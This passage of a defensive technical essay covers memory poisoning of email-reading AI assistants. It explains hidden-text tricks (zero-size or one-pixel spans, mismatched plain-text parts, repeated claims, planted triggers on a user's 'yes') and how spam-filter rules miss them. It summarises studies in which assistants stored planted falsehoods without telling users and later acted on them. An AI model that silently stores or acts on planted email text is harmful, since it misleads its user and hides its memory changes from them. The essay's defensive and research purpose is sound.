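Spam filters can score hidden text without removing it. Rspamd's *html.lua* has rules that raise a message's spam score for invisible blocks in any of five common tags. The rule for hidden blocks adds 0.05 points for the first one and reaches a full point at ten. A message with only an HTML part gets 0.2 points for that alone. Low scores make sense for a spam filter because legitimate emails also hide things. But with scores this low, an invoice with one hidden sentence will almost certainly be delivered, so the pipeline has to remove the sentence.

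The deeper problem is that a filter has to predict what a person can see, which Wilton, in the same discussion, called partly "a human physiology question". A spammer can try colours and sizes until a message looks right, while the filter needs a formula that predicts the result. He suggested beginning with the trivial cases, which would deal with most of the spam of the time. That is reasonable for spam, where the user deletes the few messages that get through, but less reassuring for an assistant's memory, where one successful write is enough to plant a false note.

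### Rendering the message and reading the picture

The alternative is to display the message as a mail program would, take a screenshot, and run text recognition (OCR) on it. The pipeline then doesn't need a rule for each way of hiding text, because words that don't appear in the screenshot don't reach the model.

Microsoft said in September 2026 that the filters in Defender, its email-security product, can take a picture of a message's contents, extract the visible text and analyse it. Microsoft presents this as a way around invisible characters that split up words, and warns that a filter without it may miss such an attack. It advises other defenders to strip or normalise those characters before checking the text against any rules. Microsoft describes the picture method only for filtering. It doesn't say that Copilot reads text obtained this way, or how many messages are analysed like this.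 It also reports that defences that didn't depend on detecting the characters directly, such as the reputation of senders and links, flagged over 99 percent of the campaign's messages. So a large provider has the method working in a mail filter, but its value for an assistant remains to be shown.

The two methods have different costs and fail in different places:

| | Removing hidden text by rule | Reading the picture |
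|---|---|---|
| Work per message | Parsing and some arithmetic | A browser engine, an image and text recognition |
| A hiding trick nobody anticipated | Probably gets through | Probably caught |
| Text almost the colour of its background | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the recognition software, which may read fainter text than a person can |
| Words inside an image | Lost | Recovered, if the image loads |
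| Amounts and reference numbers | Exact | May contain misread digits |
| Addresses behind links | Available | Lost unless the pipeline also reads the HTML |

Compute was already a concern in 2004, when Wilton pointed out that his proposal could mean rendering each message twice. Parsing HTML now takes little compute, but starting a browser engine for every newsletter still adds some overhead. For safety, the engine also has to run without scripts or network access, so remote images don't load and any words in them are missing from the rendered message.

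For an invoice, a misread digit may be the worst failure. If the software reading the picture confuses a 3 with an 8, the assistant can store a wrong account number without any attacker being involved. A developer could avoid this by taking the characters from the HTML and using the picture only to confirm that they appear. The assistant would keep "invoice 20386" if the picture contains something close to it in the same place. This requires software to read both the HTML and the picture, plus a rule for near matches, but it keeps numbers exact and catches hiding tricks that no rule covers yet.

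### Which screen counts

The hardest objection to the whole approach is that both methods assume an email has a single displayed version. The same message can look different on a phone and a laptop, in two mail programs, or before and after the user changes a setting.

Width is the most common reason. Cisco Talos notes that legitimate marketing emails often include several complete layouts and use display rules to show the one that fits the reader's screen. According to TechRadar's *Criminals are using CSS to get around filters and track email usage*, which quotes Cisco Talos, style rules can detect screen size, resolution and colour depth. An attacker could use such rules to show the remark about the supplier only on wide screens. If the pipeline renders the message at desktop width and the recipient reads mail on a phone, the assistant gets thirty words that the recipient doesn't see, and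 neither method removes them.

Dark mode causes a similar difference. White text with no stated background is invisible on a white page but readable on a black one. The 2003 SpamAssassin patch treated the background as white when the message didn't specify one, which was a safe assumption at the time.

Mail programs also differ in what they display. One style property hides text only in Outlook, and desktop versions of Outlook have long displayed the contents of specially marked comments that other programs skip. Many inboxes also show a line of preheader text after the subject. Senders usually hide this line in the message itself, so the recipient reads it in the list but can't find it after opening the email. An assistant that reads only the displayed message would miss words the recipient has seen.

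A third alternative part can make it harder to determine what the recipient sees. A meeting invitation often includes a calendar version, which the mail program uses to build a card with the time and place. If the card shows Tuesday and the HTML shows Wednesday, a pipeline that reads only the HTML gets the wrong day. Some senders also include an interactive version in a restricted form of HTML called AMP, which Gmail may display instead of the ordinary HTML part. An interactive version can fetch new content from the sender when the recipient opens it, so what a pipeline reads at delivery may not match what the recipient sees.

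Most of these objections have decent answers. The company that runs the mailbox is much better placed than an outside connector to know what the recipient saw, because it also makes the program that displays the message. Google could give Gemini the text that Gmail shows. A connector that uses Gmail's API has to guess which version the recipient saw, because the API doesn't record it.

An outside developer can render the message several times, such as at phone and desktop widths and in light and dark mode, and keep only the words that appear every time. This works with legitimate layouts because the phone and desktop versions mostly contain the same words, even though different elements display them. It removes a remark that appears only on wide screens, but also a legitimate "tap to call" button that appears only on phones, which is a small loss. This requires several renderings per message,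 or several passes through the rules.

For a calendar version, the pipeline can read the time and place from the calendar part, since that is what the recipient's card shows. For an interactive version, it can use the ordinary HTML and treat the result as less certain.

Even so, what the assistant reads won't exactly match what the recipient sees. The plain-text part doesn't vary with the screen, but most recipients don't see it at all. It is also easier to exploit, because a sender only has to type into it, whereas exploiting the differences between screens requires guessing correctly both how the pipeline renders messages and how the recipient reads them. Those differences are a good reason for developers not to promise that the assistant reads exactly what the user reads, but they don't justify giving up on a close match.

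### How Rspamd picks the displayed part

Choosing a part comes first, and Rspamd has a function for it. Rspamd's *Module lua_mime* describes get_displayed_text_part as returning "the most relevant displayed content from an email", and the source code, *lua_mime.lua*, shows the procedure.

The function keeps the last HTML part and the first plain-text part that aren't attachments. Among the attachments, it considers only HTML files smaller than 100 kilobytes. It returns the HTML part if that contains at least ten words, and otherwise the plain-text part if that does. If both are shorter, it returns the HTML attachment or, if there isn't one, whatever short part exists, preferring HTML. In a comment, the developers call the ten-word minimum arbitrary.

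This reading order is sensible for a mail filter, and it handles the empty and near-empty parts that cause problems for many connectors. Some of its choices would matter more in an assistant. Suppose a sender puts the whole invoice in an image, with only eight words of HTML around it. The recipient sees the invoice, but the function finds fewer than ten words in the HTML part and returns the plain-text part, which the recipient doesn't see and the sender can fill with anything. As with the connectors' fallbacks, the sender can choose which part the function returns.

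Keeping only the last HTML part also means that if a mailing list adds its footer as a separate HTML part, the function discards the letter's HTML and keeps the footer. The footer becomes the displayed text if it has at least ten words; otherwise the function uses the plain-text part. In both cases the recipient's mail program would probably have shown the letter and the footer together.

The function only selects a part; the rules described earlier determine whether the words inside it are visible. Its choice already affects what a language model reads, since Rspamd 3.13.2 can anonymise a message by sending the content of the selected part to a model with a request to remove personal data. That use is harmless because it produces only a cleaned-up copy of one email. An assistant that used the same function to decide what to remember would be basing a much more lasting record on an arbitrary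 threshold.

### The invoice, with the false claim in two places

In the original invoice, the plain-text part has 130 words and the HTML part has 100. Rspamd's function would return the HTML part because it has well over ten words. All 100 are in ordinary type, so removing hidden text changes nothing, and a picture of the message would contain the same words. The model receives the invoice number, amount, due date and closing, but not the thirty words about the preferred supplier, so the assistant has nothing false to store.

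Now suppose the sender moves the thirty words into the HTML part, inside a span (a tag that groups words so that a style can apply to them) with a font size of zero. The plain-text part contains only the ordinary 100 words, and the recipient's screen looks exactly as before.

A pipeline that chooses the HTML part and only strips the tags now gives the model 130 words. One that applies Stakhov's tests catches the span at the second test and gives the model 100. If the sender sets the size to one pixel instead, the size test no longer catches the span. Unless the span's colour also matches the background, the model receives all 130 words, while the recipient sees at most a faint line. Text recognition on an image of the message would most likely still yield 100, because it can't read letters one pixel high.

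The original fools a connector that reads the plain-text part, and this variant fools a tag-stripping pipeline that reads the HTML part. Neither is fooled by the other version. A sender who doesn't know which kind the recipient uses can put the thirty words in both parts and fool either one. Only a pipeline that recovers the displayed text gets 100 words every time.

The sender's remaining option is to display the false claim, perhaps by putting the thirty words in small grey type in the invoice's footer. The displayed text and the text the model reads would then both have 130 words. This satisfies the principle because the recipient could have read the claim, but the assistant will read a footer that most recipients skip. If the assistant stores the claim, the user can later trace it to the footer, provided the email still exists and the stored note records the source.

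Reading only the displayed text also has a drawback when it works. The assistant summarises the original invoice correctly and discards the plain-text part. The user gets the right amount and due date, but no hint that the supplier, or somebody using the supplier's account, tried to show the assistant thirty extra words. Neither the user nor the assistant has any new reason to distrust the next invoice from that address.

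## The case for comparing the versions and holding back what the recipient could not see

A pipeline that compared the versions before discarding one could keep the unseen words from the model and still tell the user they exist. Mismatched versions were reaching spam filters more than twenty years ago, and one filter still includes code to compare the parts.

### Innocent prose beside the advertisement

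Graham-Cumming (2003), a programmer who collected spammers' tricks, described one called "MIME is Money". The spammer puts the advertisement in the HTML part, where the recipient will see it, and bogus text in the plain-text part.

A year later Leonid (2004) raised the problem with the developers of SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns from each user's mail which words are typical of spam and which of legitimate messages. In *Score multipart/alternative separately*, he wrote that he was seeing more and more spam with a piece of prose as plain text and an advertisement as HTML. If a filter pools the words of both, the prose offsets the advertisement. In May he added an extreme case, a 75-kilobyte spam whose plain-text part was a long list of random words. It scored exactly 0.50, halfway between legitimate and spam. SpamBayes bases its score on at most 150 words by default, and Leonid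 found that the list contained enough words typical of his own legitimate mail to reach that limit before the advertisement's words could count.

He proposed scoring the message twice, once as if the plain-text part were empty and once as if the HTML part were. SpamBayes gives each message a "ham" score for its resemblance to legitimate mail and a spam score for its resemblance to spam. The message would get the lower of the two ham scores and the higher of the two spam scores. Suppose the prose alone gets 0.97 for ham and 0.04 for spam, and the advertisement alone gets 0.05 and 0.98. The message would end up with 0.05 for ham and 0.98 for spam, however much prose the spammer added. Leonid argued that "any disparity is by itself a spam indicator".

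The request was still open in December 2005. Other filters have also been slow to keep the parts separate. Wilton (2022), in *Add rule types for text body and HTML body separately*, asked SpamAssassin's developers for rules that scan only the plain text or only the HTML, because he believed the ordinary rules scan both together.

### How SpamAssassin compares the parts

SpamAssassin does have one test that sets the two parts against each other. The code is in SpamAssassin's *BodyEval.pm* and works like this:

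1. Find each multipart/alternative container. Messages without one skip the test, as does one kind of calendar invitation.
2. Turn each text part in the container into plain words, splitting at white space. Ignore anything with no letter, digit or underscore in it, such as a bullet point or a ruled line.
3. Count how often each distinct word occurs in the HTML and how often in the plain text.
4. Remove from the HTML list every word that occurs at least as often in the plain text.
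5. Divide the number of words left by the number of distinct HTML words at the start. If the message has several containers, keep the highest result.

As a formula, the difference is

d = 100 × (HTML words left over) / (distinct HTML words)

The developers write in a comment that both parts should in theory contain the same words, giving a difference of 0%.

Two rules use these counts, and SpamAssassin sets their thresholds in a separate rules file. MPART_ALT_DIFF fires when d is above 99%. MPART_ALT_DIFF_COUNT fires when the plain text has more than three times as many distinct words as the HTML, provided the HTML has at least two.

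For the supplier's invoice, all 100 words in the HTML list are also in the plain text, so d is 0%. The plain text has 130 distinct words, so the ratio is 1.3. Neither rule is triggered. Even if the sender had added 200 distinct words instead of 30, the ratio would be exactly 3, and the rule requires more than 3.

The sender could even have replaced the whole letter. If the HTML has 100 distinct words and shares only one with the plain text, such as the invoice number, d is 99%, which does not exceed the 99% threshold.

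An honest newsletter might have 400 distinct words in its HTML and a six-word plain-text stub that sends the reader to a web page. If the stub shares no words with the newsletter, all 400 HTML words are left over, d is 100%, and MPART_ALT_DIFF fires. If four of the stub's words also appear in the HTML, 396 are left over, d is 99%, and the rule doesn't fire.

Another innocent cause is that one version is blank, which Buttondown's *MPART_ALT_DIFF*, a help page from a newsletter service, calls extremely common. The code does count a blank plain-text part as a mismatch, but it skips a blank HTML part unless that part contains an image. It then adds a placeholder that can't match any word, so a poster sent as a picture scores as a 100% mismatch even if the plain text describes it perfectly.

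An interactive AMP version would also cause a false alarm, even when all the versions agree. SpamAssassin's *Node.pm*, the file that decodes each part, treats AMP as HTML, so the comparison adds the words of both to one list. Suppose the AMP, HTML and plain-text versions all contain the same 100 words, once each. Every word then counts twice on the HTML side and once on the plain-text side, so the fourth step removes nothing and the message scores 100%.

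SpamAssassin limits the damage by treating the result as a hint. It adds up points from many rules and by default marks a message as spam at 5.0 points, according to its manual page. In a SpamAssassin score file, MPART_ALT_DIFF is worth between 0.595 and 2.246 points and MPART_ALT_DIFF_COUNT between 1.112 and 2.799, depending on which other kinds of test the administrator has switched on. Together they exceed the threshold in only one configuration, where they total 5.045. This is a sensible use of a weak signal when the only decision is where to file a message. An assistant's software has to decide about each sentence, so a score for the whole message is of little use to it.

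### Measuring the other direction

SpamAssassin's difference answers the question of how much of the HTML is missing from the plain text. That suits a filter that wants to know whether the advertisement on the screen has any counterpart in the other part. The risk to an assistant that reads plain text lies in words that are in the plain text and missing from the HTML:

u = 100 × (distinct plain-text words absent from the HTML) / (distinct plain-text words)

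For the invoice, u is 30/130, or 23%, so the planted words are measurable in this direction even though they gave a difference of zero in the other.

A rule that fires at, say, 20% would flag some honest emails. Suppose the plain text reads "Please pay invoice 20386 by 14 October." and the HTML reads "Payment for invoice 20386 is due on 14 October." Three of the seven plain-text words are absent from the HTML, so u is 43%, nearly twice the figure for the invoice with the planted claim. The newsletter's stub scores 100%. A sender can also lower the figure by writing a longer letter. The same thirty words beside 970 that match would score 3%.

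Another weakness of counting words is that it ignores their order. "Pay the new account, not the old one" and "Pay the old account, not the new one" contain the same words the same number of times, so the difference between them is 0% in both directions. But a recipient who follows one sentence and an assistant that stores the other will send money to different accounts.

The comparison is more useful for finding which sentences the recipient couldn't see, so that the software can act on those without judging the whole message.

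### Why agreement between the parts proves little

Before it can do that, the software needs the right text from the HTML part. In SpamAssassin, the function rendered() strips the markup and returns all the words, including hidden ones. According to a comment in the comparison code, only the "rendered" version of each part matters, which a reader could mistake for the version on the recipient's screen. Two companion functions return the visible and invisible text separately, but the comparison doesn't use them.

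The distinction matters because of a rule that looks safe at first sight, which is to give the assistant only the text that both parts share. It works on the original invoice, where the thirty words are in one part. It also works if the sender hides them in the HTML and leaves them out of the plain text. It fails when the sender hides them in the HTML and repeats them in the plain text:

| Where the sender puts the thirty words | HTML words missing from the plain text | Ratio of plain-text words to HTML words | Words in common, hidden text included | Words in common, displayed text only |
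|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text part only | 0 of 100 (0%) | 1.30 | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden in the HTML part only | 30 of 130 (23%) | 0.77 | 100 | 100 |
| Hidden in the HTML part and repeated in the plain text | 0 of 130 (0%) | 1.00 | **130** | 100 |

In the last row, SpamAssassin's two measures show perfect agreement, but the shared text contains the false claim. The same sender wrote both copies and could easily repeat a sentence, so the match is not the good evidence it would be if the copies came from independent sources.

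Replacing the call to rendered() with a call to the function for visible text would fix the case in the table, because the thirty words would then count only on the plain-text side. How well this worked on other emails would depend on the rules for visibility. The HTML code in SpamAssassin 4.0.2 treats text as invisible if it is smaller than 8 pixels, if a style written on the element removes or hides it, or if its colour is too close to the background. It doesn't apply the styles in a message's style block, so it would miss the phishing email described earlier, which defined its zero-size style there.

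It would also fail to detect a trick that SANS Internet Storm Center's *When spammers use your own e-mails* describes. Spammers took genuine emails, put their own link at the top, and then opened an HTML title tag that they never closed. Outlook treated the original email as part of the page's title, so it displayed the link but none of the original email. SpamAssassin's code stores a title's words separately but also includes them in the body as visible text. If the sender repeated those words in the plain-text part, the two parts would seem to agree.

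### Sorting the sentences

A pipeline can use the procedure below to compare the two versions and decide what to do with each sentence. The procedure combines components that spam filters already have with sentence alignment, which they lack.

1. **Extract the displayed text.** Put the hidden text aside, with a note of the style that hid each piece.
2. **Normalize copies of all the text.** Convert capitals to small letters, curly quotation marks to straight ones and runs of white space to single spaces. Delete invisible characters, rejoin wrapped lines, and remove the asterisks that some converters put around bold words. These copies serve only for comparison.
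3. **Split each copy into sentences.** A list item or a table row counts as one sentence.
4. **Pair the sentences.** For each sentence in the plain text or the hidden text, find the most similar displayed sentence and decide whether the two match.
5. **Sort them into three classes.** A displayed sentence with a match in the plain text is shared. A displayed sentence without one is displayed-only. A sentence from the plain text or the hidden text that matches no displayed sentence is unseen-only.

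The order of the first two steps matters. In the discussion that Wilton opened in 2004, another developer posted a spam email that scattered the letters of several drug names through hidden prose. The names become whole words again only when the hidden text is removed, so software that split the text into words first would compare fragments.

Removing text can also join words that should be separate. *Visible text*, a definition from the accessibility testing company Siteimprove, keeps visible text and drops hidden text, but it counts a piece of text containing only white space as a single space if the browser lays it out, even when it isn't visible. Without that space, "invoice" and "20386" might become one word that matches nothing in the plain text.

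The two versions need to be normalized before they are compared. SpamAssassin does not normalize punctuation, so it counts "Total" in bold type and the "\*Total\*" that a converter makes from it as different words. It also treats "don't" with a straight apostrophe and "don’t" with a curly one as different words.

For the fourth step, a simple measure that respects word order is

s = 1 − e/n

where e is the smallest number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other, and n is the number of words in the longer sentence. The two sentences about the new and the old account differ by two replacements in eight words, so s is 0.75. A developer might accept a match at 0.9, but no threshold is safe by itself. Adding "not" to a twenty-word sentence gives 1 − 1/21, or 0.95. The software should therefore also require that all numbers, dates, names, addresses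 and negations agree. The 0.9 is a starting point for testing on real mail.

Each class then has its own rule:

| Class | What the model reads | What may enter memory |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | The displayed wording | The sentence, recorded as the sender's claim, with the sender, the date and the message identifier |
| Displayed-only | The displayed wording | The same, unless an unseen sentence contradicts it on a number, date or name |
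| Unseen-only | Nothing | Nothing |

Shared and displayed-only sentences get nearly the same treatment because a sender can make a displayed-only sentence shared by copying it into the other version. If the assistant stored only shared sentences, it would remember nothing from the newsletter with the six-word stub, and an attacker could still get a false claim stored by putting it in both versions.

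The exception for contradictions covers stale copies, such as an October invoice whose plain-text part still gives September's due date. The sentences giving the due date differ only in the month, but that still counts as a mismatch. The assistant answers with the October date, because that is the one the user sees, and mentions that the other version has a different date. It stores neither date until the user has settled which is right.

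Both versions of the invoice contain the 100 displayed words, but the thirty planted words appear only in the text the recipient could not see, so the model reads just the 100. The same happens with the two variants in the table above, as long as the first step recognises the hidden span.

The model receives only displayed text, so a mistake in pairing sentences between the two versions can't let a planted sentence through. It can only mislabel a sentence or suppress a warning. A mistake in extracting the displayed text is much worse. If the rules overlook a one-pixel span, its words reach the model labeled as displayed-only, or as shared if the sender repeated them in the plain text. Nearly all the protection comes from the extraction, so a developer who has time to build only the extraction or the comparison should build the extraction.

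Comparing the versions also means the pipeline can warn the user that the supplier's message contains thirty words that don't appear on the screen. The software should build this warning from a fixed sentence and a number, with no words from the email, because a model would have to read the planted text before it could write the warning.

Withholding the text the recipient could not see doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Some developers may prefer to show the model that text, labelled with its source, because a capable model can judge whether something is suspicious. The model might recognise a crude instruction as suspicious, but it would have little evidence for judging a remark about a preferred supplier.

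### Paraphrases, links, tables and translations

Emails from honest senders are a harder case for the procedure than the invoice. A sender who writes the plain-text part by hand will probably reword it, as in the earlier example of the payment due on 14 October. No count of shared words would match those two sentences, so the procedure labels the HTML sentence displayed-only and the plain-text sentence unseen-only. The assistant still reads the same fact in the displayed wording, but if the notice appears for every reworded sentence, users will soon ignore it.

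A second language model could check whether two sentences mean the same thing. It would have to read the planted text, so it should have no memory or tools, and the software should accept only fixed answers from it, such as "same" or "different". Its answer should only affect whether the notice appears. A sender who gets a wrong answer from it could then avoid the notice but still couldn't reach the assistant's notes. The software should first check numbers, dates and negations by rule, since two sentences can be about the same payment but disagree on the amount.

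Links make the two versions disagree because an HTML part can put an address behind the words "Pay online", while a plain-text part has to write the address out. SpamAssassin stores link addresses apart from the text, so it counts each written-out address as a word that the HTML lacks, and a newsletter with sixty links can have sixty such words. The pipeline should count an address in the plain text as shared if it matches a link target in the displayed part of the HTML. Some sending services replace the links in the HTML with tracking addresses, which prevents a match. An unmatched address should stay unseen-only, because the assistant can take the working address from the link the user would click.

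In 2005 Wilton noticed the opposite pattern in a spam that had many links in its HTML and none in its plain text, and wanted to see test results for a rule that looked for this. The pattern means little for an assistant, since any legitimate newsletter whose plain text is only a stub looks the same.

Tables are harder because their text isn't divided into sentences. SpamAssassin's HTML code adds a space at each cell and nothing at the end of a row, so an invoice with ten lines becomes one long run of words. That doesn't affect a word count, but it makes aligning the two versions impossible. The pipeline has to keep the rows apart and compare the cells within each row, ignoring the lines and dashes that a plain-text version uses to imitate a table. If it pooled the whole table, a plain-text part that swapped the prices of two items would appear to agree with the HTML.

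The order of cells in the source may also differ from the order in which a person reads them. JunkMatcher's *Pathological Study of Junk Mails* shows a spam message whose tables split the text among aligned cells, so that it made sense only on the screen. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reports a similar trick from Graham-Cumming's talk, with words written vertically in the source and reassembled by a table. He concluded that filters need to understand how HTML looks to the user. A pipeline that extracts text from such a message by rule gets fragments. No plain-text sentence matches them, so the procedure withholds all of the plain text, and the model has only the fragments to summarise. The summary will be poor, but it will contain nothing planted in the plain text. Reading a picture of the message would recover the words in the right order.

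A picture also helps with the poster mentioned earlier. If the pipeline can't read the image, it classes the plain-text description as unseen-only, even though the recipient read much the same words on the poster. The assistant should then say that the message is an image it couldn't read. If it fell back to the plain text, it could use words the recipient may not have seen, which the procedure is meant to prevent.

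When one version is a translation of the other, almost nothing matches. Suppose the supplier's HTML is in German, with 100 distinct words, and the plain text is in English. The invoice number, the amount, the due date and two names might be the only five words in common. SpamAssassin would find 95 of the 100 words unmatched, and MPART_ALT_DIFF wouldn't fire. The procedure gives the model the German text and withholds the English, which is right if the recipient reads the German on the screen. Some senders put both languages in each part, one below the other, and then the sentences align as usual.

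To decide whether to notify the user, the pipeline can compare items that translation doesn't change, such as numbers. If the English version contains an account number that the German one lacks, the user should know. But an English sentence about a preferred supplier has no number to compare, so the pipeline would have to translate one version to find that the sentence has no German counterpart. Without translating, the pipeline still withholds the planted sentence but can't tell the user that the sentence differs from an honest translation.

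### A record of the withheld text

Software that withholds hidden text will sometimes withhold visible text by mistake. Buttondown's *HTML_FONT_LOW_CONTRAST* explains how SpamAssassin can misjudge white words on a black background. If the filter misses the style that sets the background, it treats the background as white and the words as hidden. In an invoice, those words could be the total in the coloured bar at the bottom.

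In SpamAssassin's *Bayes can be circumvented by faking invisible or near-invisible text* (2004), a contributor objected to a change that made the part of the filter that learns from words ignore invisible text. He worried that spammers would write advertisements that people could read but the filter would treat as invisible, and he produced a message that SpamAssassin classified as invisible but Firefox displayed.

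One of the developers then tested three treatments on the same collection of mail. Dropping the hidden words and labeling them to separate them from ordinary words each let 270 spam messages through, while keeping them unlabeled let 261 through. Each treatment flagged two legitimate messages by mistake. The differences are too small to settle much, and they concern a filter, which can use a hidden word as evidence about the sender. The developer still preferred labels to deletion, because spammers could exploit deletion.

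An assistant's pipeline can follow the same reasoning by keeping the unseen-only text where neither the model nor its search tools can reach it. For each message, the record should contain:

- the message identifier, the sender's address, the time of arrival, and the result of the DKIM check;
- the withheld sentences and where each one was, either in the plain-text part or in the HTML with the style that hid it;
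- the word counts in both directions, with the version of the extraction rules that produced them;
- the identifiers of any notes the assistant wrote from the same message.

The style that hid the text is worth keeping because Cisco Talos recommends that mail filters look for questionable uses of properties such as "visibility" and "display". An administrator who sees several senders hide text with the same style can add a filter rule for it. When a developer corrects a mistake, the version number lets the pipeline reprocess the affected messages. The pipeline can then recover the total that it mistook for white-on-white text, or find a hidden span that it missed and delete the notes that came from it.

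The record has to stay out of the notes folder and any index the assistant can search. Otherwise, a question about suppliers weeks later could bring the planted sentence into the model's context as a search result. A user who wants to read the thirty words should be able to see them on a separate screen, as plain characters with no working links.

The withheld text may also be private. In the SANS Internet Storm Center case, the spammers hid real correspondence behind their link, so a record of that spam would have contained other people's email. Access to the record should be as restricted as access to the mailbox. A developer can store less private text by deleting the sentences after a few months and keeping only the counts and a hash of each sentence. The hashes would still show whether the same words arrived again from another address, though changing a single character would prevent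 a match.

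## The case for storing nothing from an email without the user's confirmation

A supplier can get past a comparison of the two versions by printing the thirty words in the invoice's footer, because displayed sentences can still enter memory as the sender's claims. Nobody asks the recipient whether they prefer that supplier.

Another view is that the assistant may read an email, summarise it and answer questions about it, but should store nothing from it in long-term memory until the user approves. Zhang and colleagues lean this way. They argue that the protection has to be inside the assistant, and they recommend source labels, a log of memory writes, and user confirmation for sensitive ones.

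### Two copies from one sender

Two matching versions can both be wrong, because the same sender wrote them. If a travel agent mistypes a departure date in a booking system, the wrong date will appear in both versions.

Repetition can even make a false claim more likely to be saved. Dash and colleagues describe attacks on the summary that an assistant saves when a session grows too long. The attacker repeats a statement, word for word or in paraphrase, and the model treats the repetition as a sign of importance. If a pipeline passes both versions of an email to the model, a sender can repeat a claim by putting it in each version.

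### How the software would ask

Dash and colleagues found that agents typically have no check between the model's decision to save something and the save itself. A developer could add one like this:

1. When the model receives text from an email, the software marks the session as containing outside text.
2. From then on, the software intercepts every change to memory, including edits to the notes files, end-of-session summaries and saved procedures.
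3. It puts each proposed note on a waiting list that the model can't read.
4. It shows the user the exact note, the sender, the date and the sentence that the note came from.
5. If the user accepts, it stores the note with its source. If the user does nothing, the proposal lapses.

Marking the whole session is crude, because some notes that have nothing to do with email will also wait for approval, but the software can't rely on the model to track which statements came from the email. The software can make an exception for words the user typed, so if the user writes "remember that I'm vegetarian", it can store that sentence as it stands.

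The user also has to approve notes outside the conversation. Dash and colleagues describe planted instructions that take effect when the user next gives a common affirmative reply, such as "yes". A user who answers "yes, thanks" to a question about the due date could then approve a note they never saw. Giving each note its own approval button avoids this.

### What Zhang and colleagues measured

The July 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues tested whether text planted in an email could change an assistant's answer in a later session. The researchers began with 200 candidate cases, wrote each false memory directly into OpenClaw's notes, and kept the 108 cases in which it changed the assistant's behaviour as intended. They used 52 to train a program that writes emails to plant false memories and kept 56 for testing. In each test, the assistant read an inbox containing ordinary emails and one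 from the attacker, then answered a question in a new session to which the false memory was relevant. The attack fully succeeded if the assistant stored the falsehood, gave the user no sign of it, and later acted on it.

Some tests used OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Others used an agent that the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Assistant and setting | Stored the falsehood | Gave no sign of it | Acted on it later | All three |
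|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, background run | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | **87.5%** |
| OpenClaw, user asks for a summary | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude agent, background run | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | **71.4%** |
| Claude agent, user asks for a summary | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| OpenClaw, user also asks what it did | 67.9% | 7.1% | 48.2% | 1.8% |
| Claude agent, user also asks what it did | 33.9% | 23.2% | 33.9% | 23.2% |

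The two bold figures correspond to 49 and 40 of the 56 cases. They don't measure how often a random false note would change an assistant's behaviour, because the researchers had already discarded the cases where it didn't. Language models also judged the outcomes.

Simple templates that directly asked the assistant to save the falsehood mostly failed. None of the five succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, but the plainest one succeeded in 78.6% of background runs with Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheaper model. A developer who chooses a cheap model for routine inbox checks may therefore lose a good deal of protection.

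The emails don't appear to have used hidden text. Zhang and colleagues describe them as text-only bodies and report no hidden styling or mismatched versions. The "stealth" they measured was that the assistant didn't tell the user what it had stored. A user who opened the email could have read the planted words, and a pipeline that extracted exactly the displayed text would have passed them to the model. This is the best evidence for a safeguard at the point of storage, because choosing the right version of the email to read would not have stopped these attacks.

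Every run began with the email already in the inbox, so the percentages don't account for spam filters or sender checks. The first author told The Hacker News that in more than half of the cases in the later Gmail test, planted text still ended up in memory without explicit notice to the user.

The researchers tried three existing defences. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text for injected instructions, missed 91.6% of the emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside material, stored the falsehood in 49.1% of cases. AgentDoG, which reviews the record of an agent's actions, missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on the Claude agent.

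They also simulated a vigilant user who asks the assistant to report what it checked and did (last two rows of the table). On OpenClaw, this exposed nearly every attempt, but the assistant still stored the falsehood in 67.9% of cases. If the assistant asked for confirmation before storing anything, the user would only have to decline, rather than find the note and delete it afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues list memory filters and content tagging among defences that reduce planting without eliminating it, but they did not test these or their other recommendations. Nobody has yet measured the effect of confirmation in these tests, so the case for it rests on how the attacks work and on the failure of other defences.

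### How long planted text lasts

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested planting false memories through 700 documents, of which only 51 were emails. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of the tests about the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2% of those tests, but in only 6.5% of the tests aimed at an agent's actions. The researchers also repeated some of the successful attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of 25 worked on each.

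The researchers then put false memories among ordinary ones and started a new conversation. When the user's request was on a related topic, the software that selects memories retrieved the false one 90% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of goal. On unrelated topics, it did so 3% to 18% of the time. Once retrieved, the false memory affected 42% to 89% of the conversations on related topics. The study tested a later session but didn't measure elapsed time, so it can't show how long a false memory would stay effective.

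Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) ran longer sequences in *MemoryDojo*. They planted an instruction, such as to send ten dollars to an account or recommend a certain hotel, in the result of one tool call, which was not always an email. The agent then carried on with ordinary tasks, for up to 60 sessions in all. They compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, for the main tests.

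In the mixed sequences, which combined office work, banking, travel and workplace chat, the agent in four of the five systems followed the instruction less often as sessions passed. The exception was Letta, which keeps a block of core memory permanently in the model's context. Its agent still followed the instruction in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

The planted text had less effect when it arrived halfway through a sequence, after the agent had built up other memories. In A-MEM, the agent followed the instruction in 44.0% of later tasks after an early planting and 31.9% after a midway one. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation, the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% and 5.3%, with Letta at zero. Even so, in Memora, the agent followed the instruction at least once in 45% of the sequences. Mem0, which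 extracts facts from a session, saved the planted text in only 61% of the runs that used ordinary attack wording, compared with 98% or more in the other four systems.

A developer can't count on any of these conditions. Old notes draw some of the model's attention away from the planted one, but an assistant set up last week has few. Yang and colleagues did not test any defences.

Planted text also spread. In the main tests with improved attack wording, the agent often retrieved planted text in a later session. In 37% to 63% of those sessions, depending on the memory system, at least part of it came from notes written or rewritten after the text was first planted. Deleting the original note would therefore leave copies behind.

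### Telling the model to be careful

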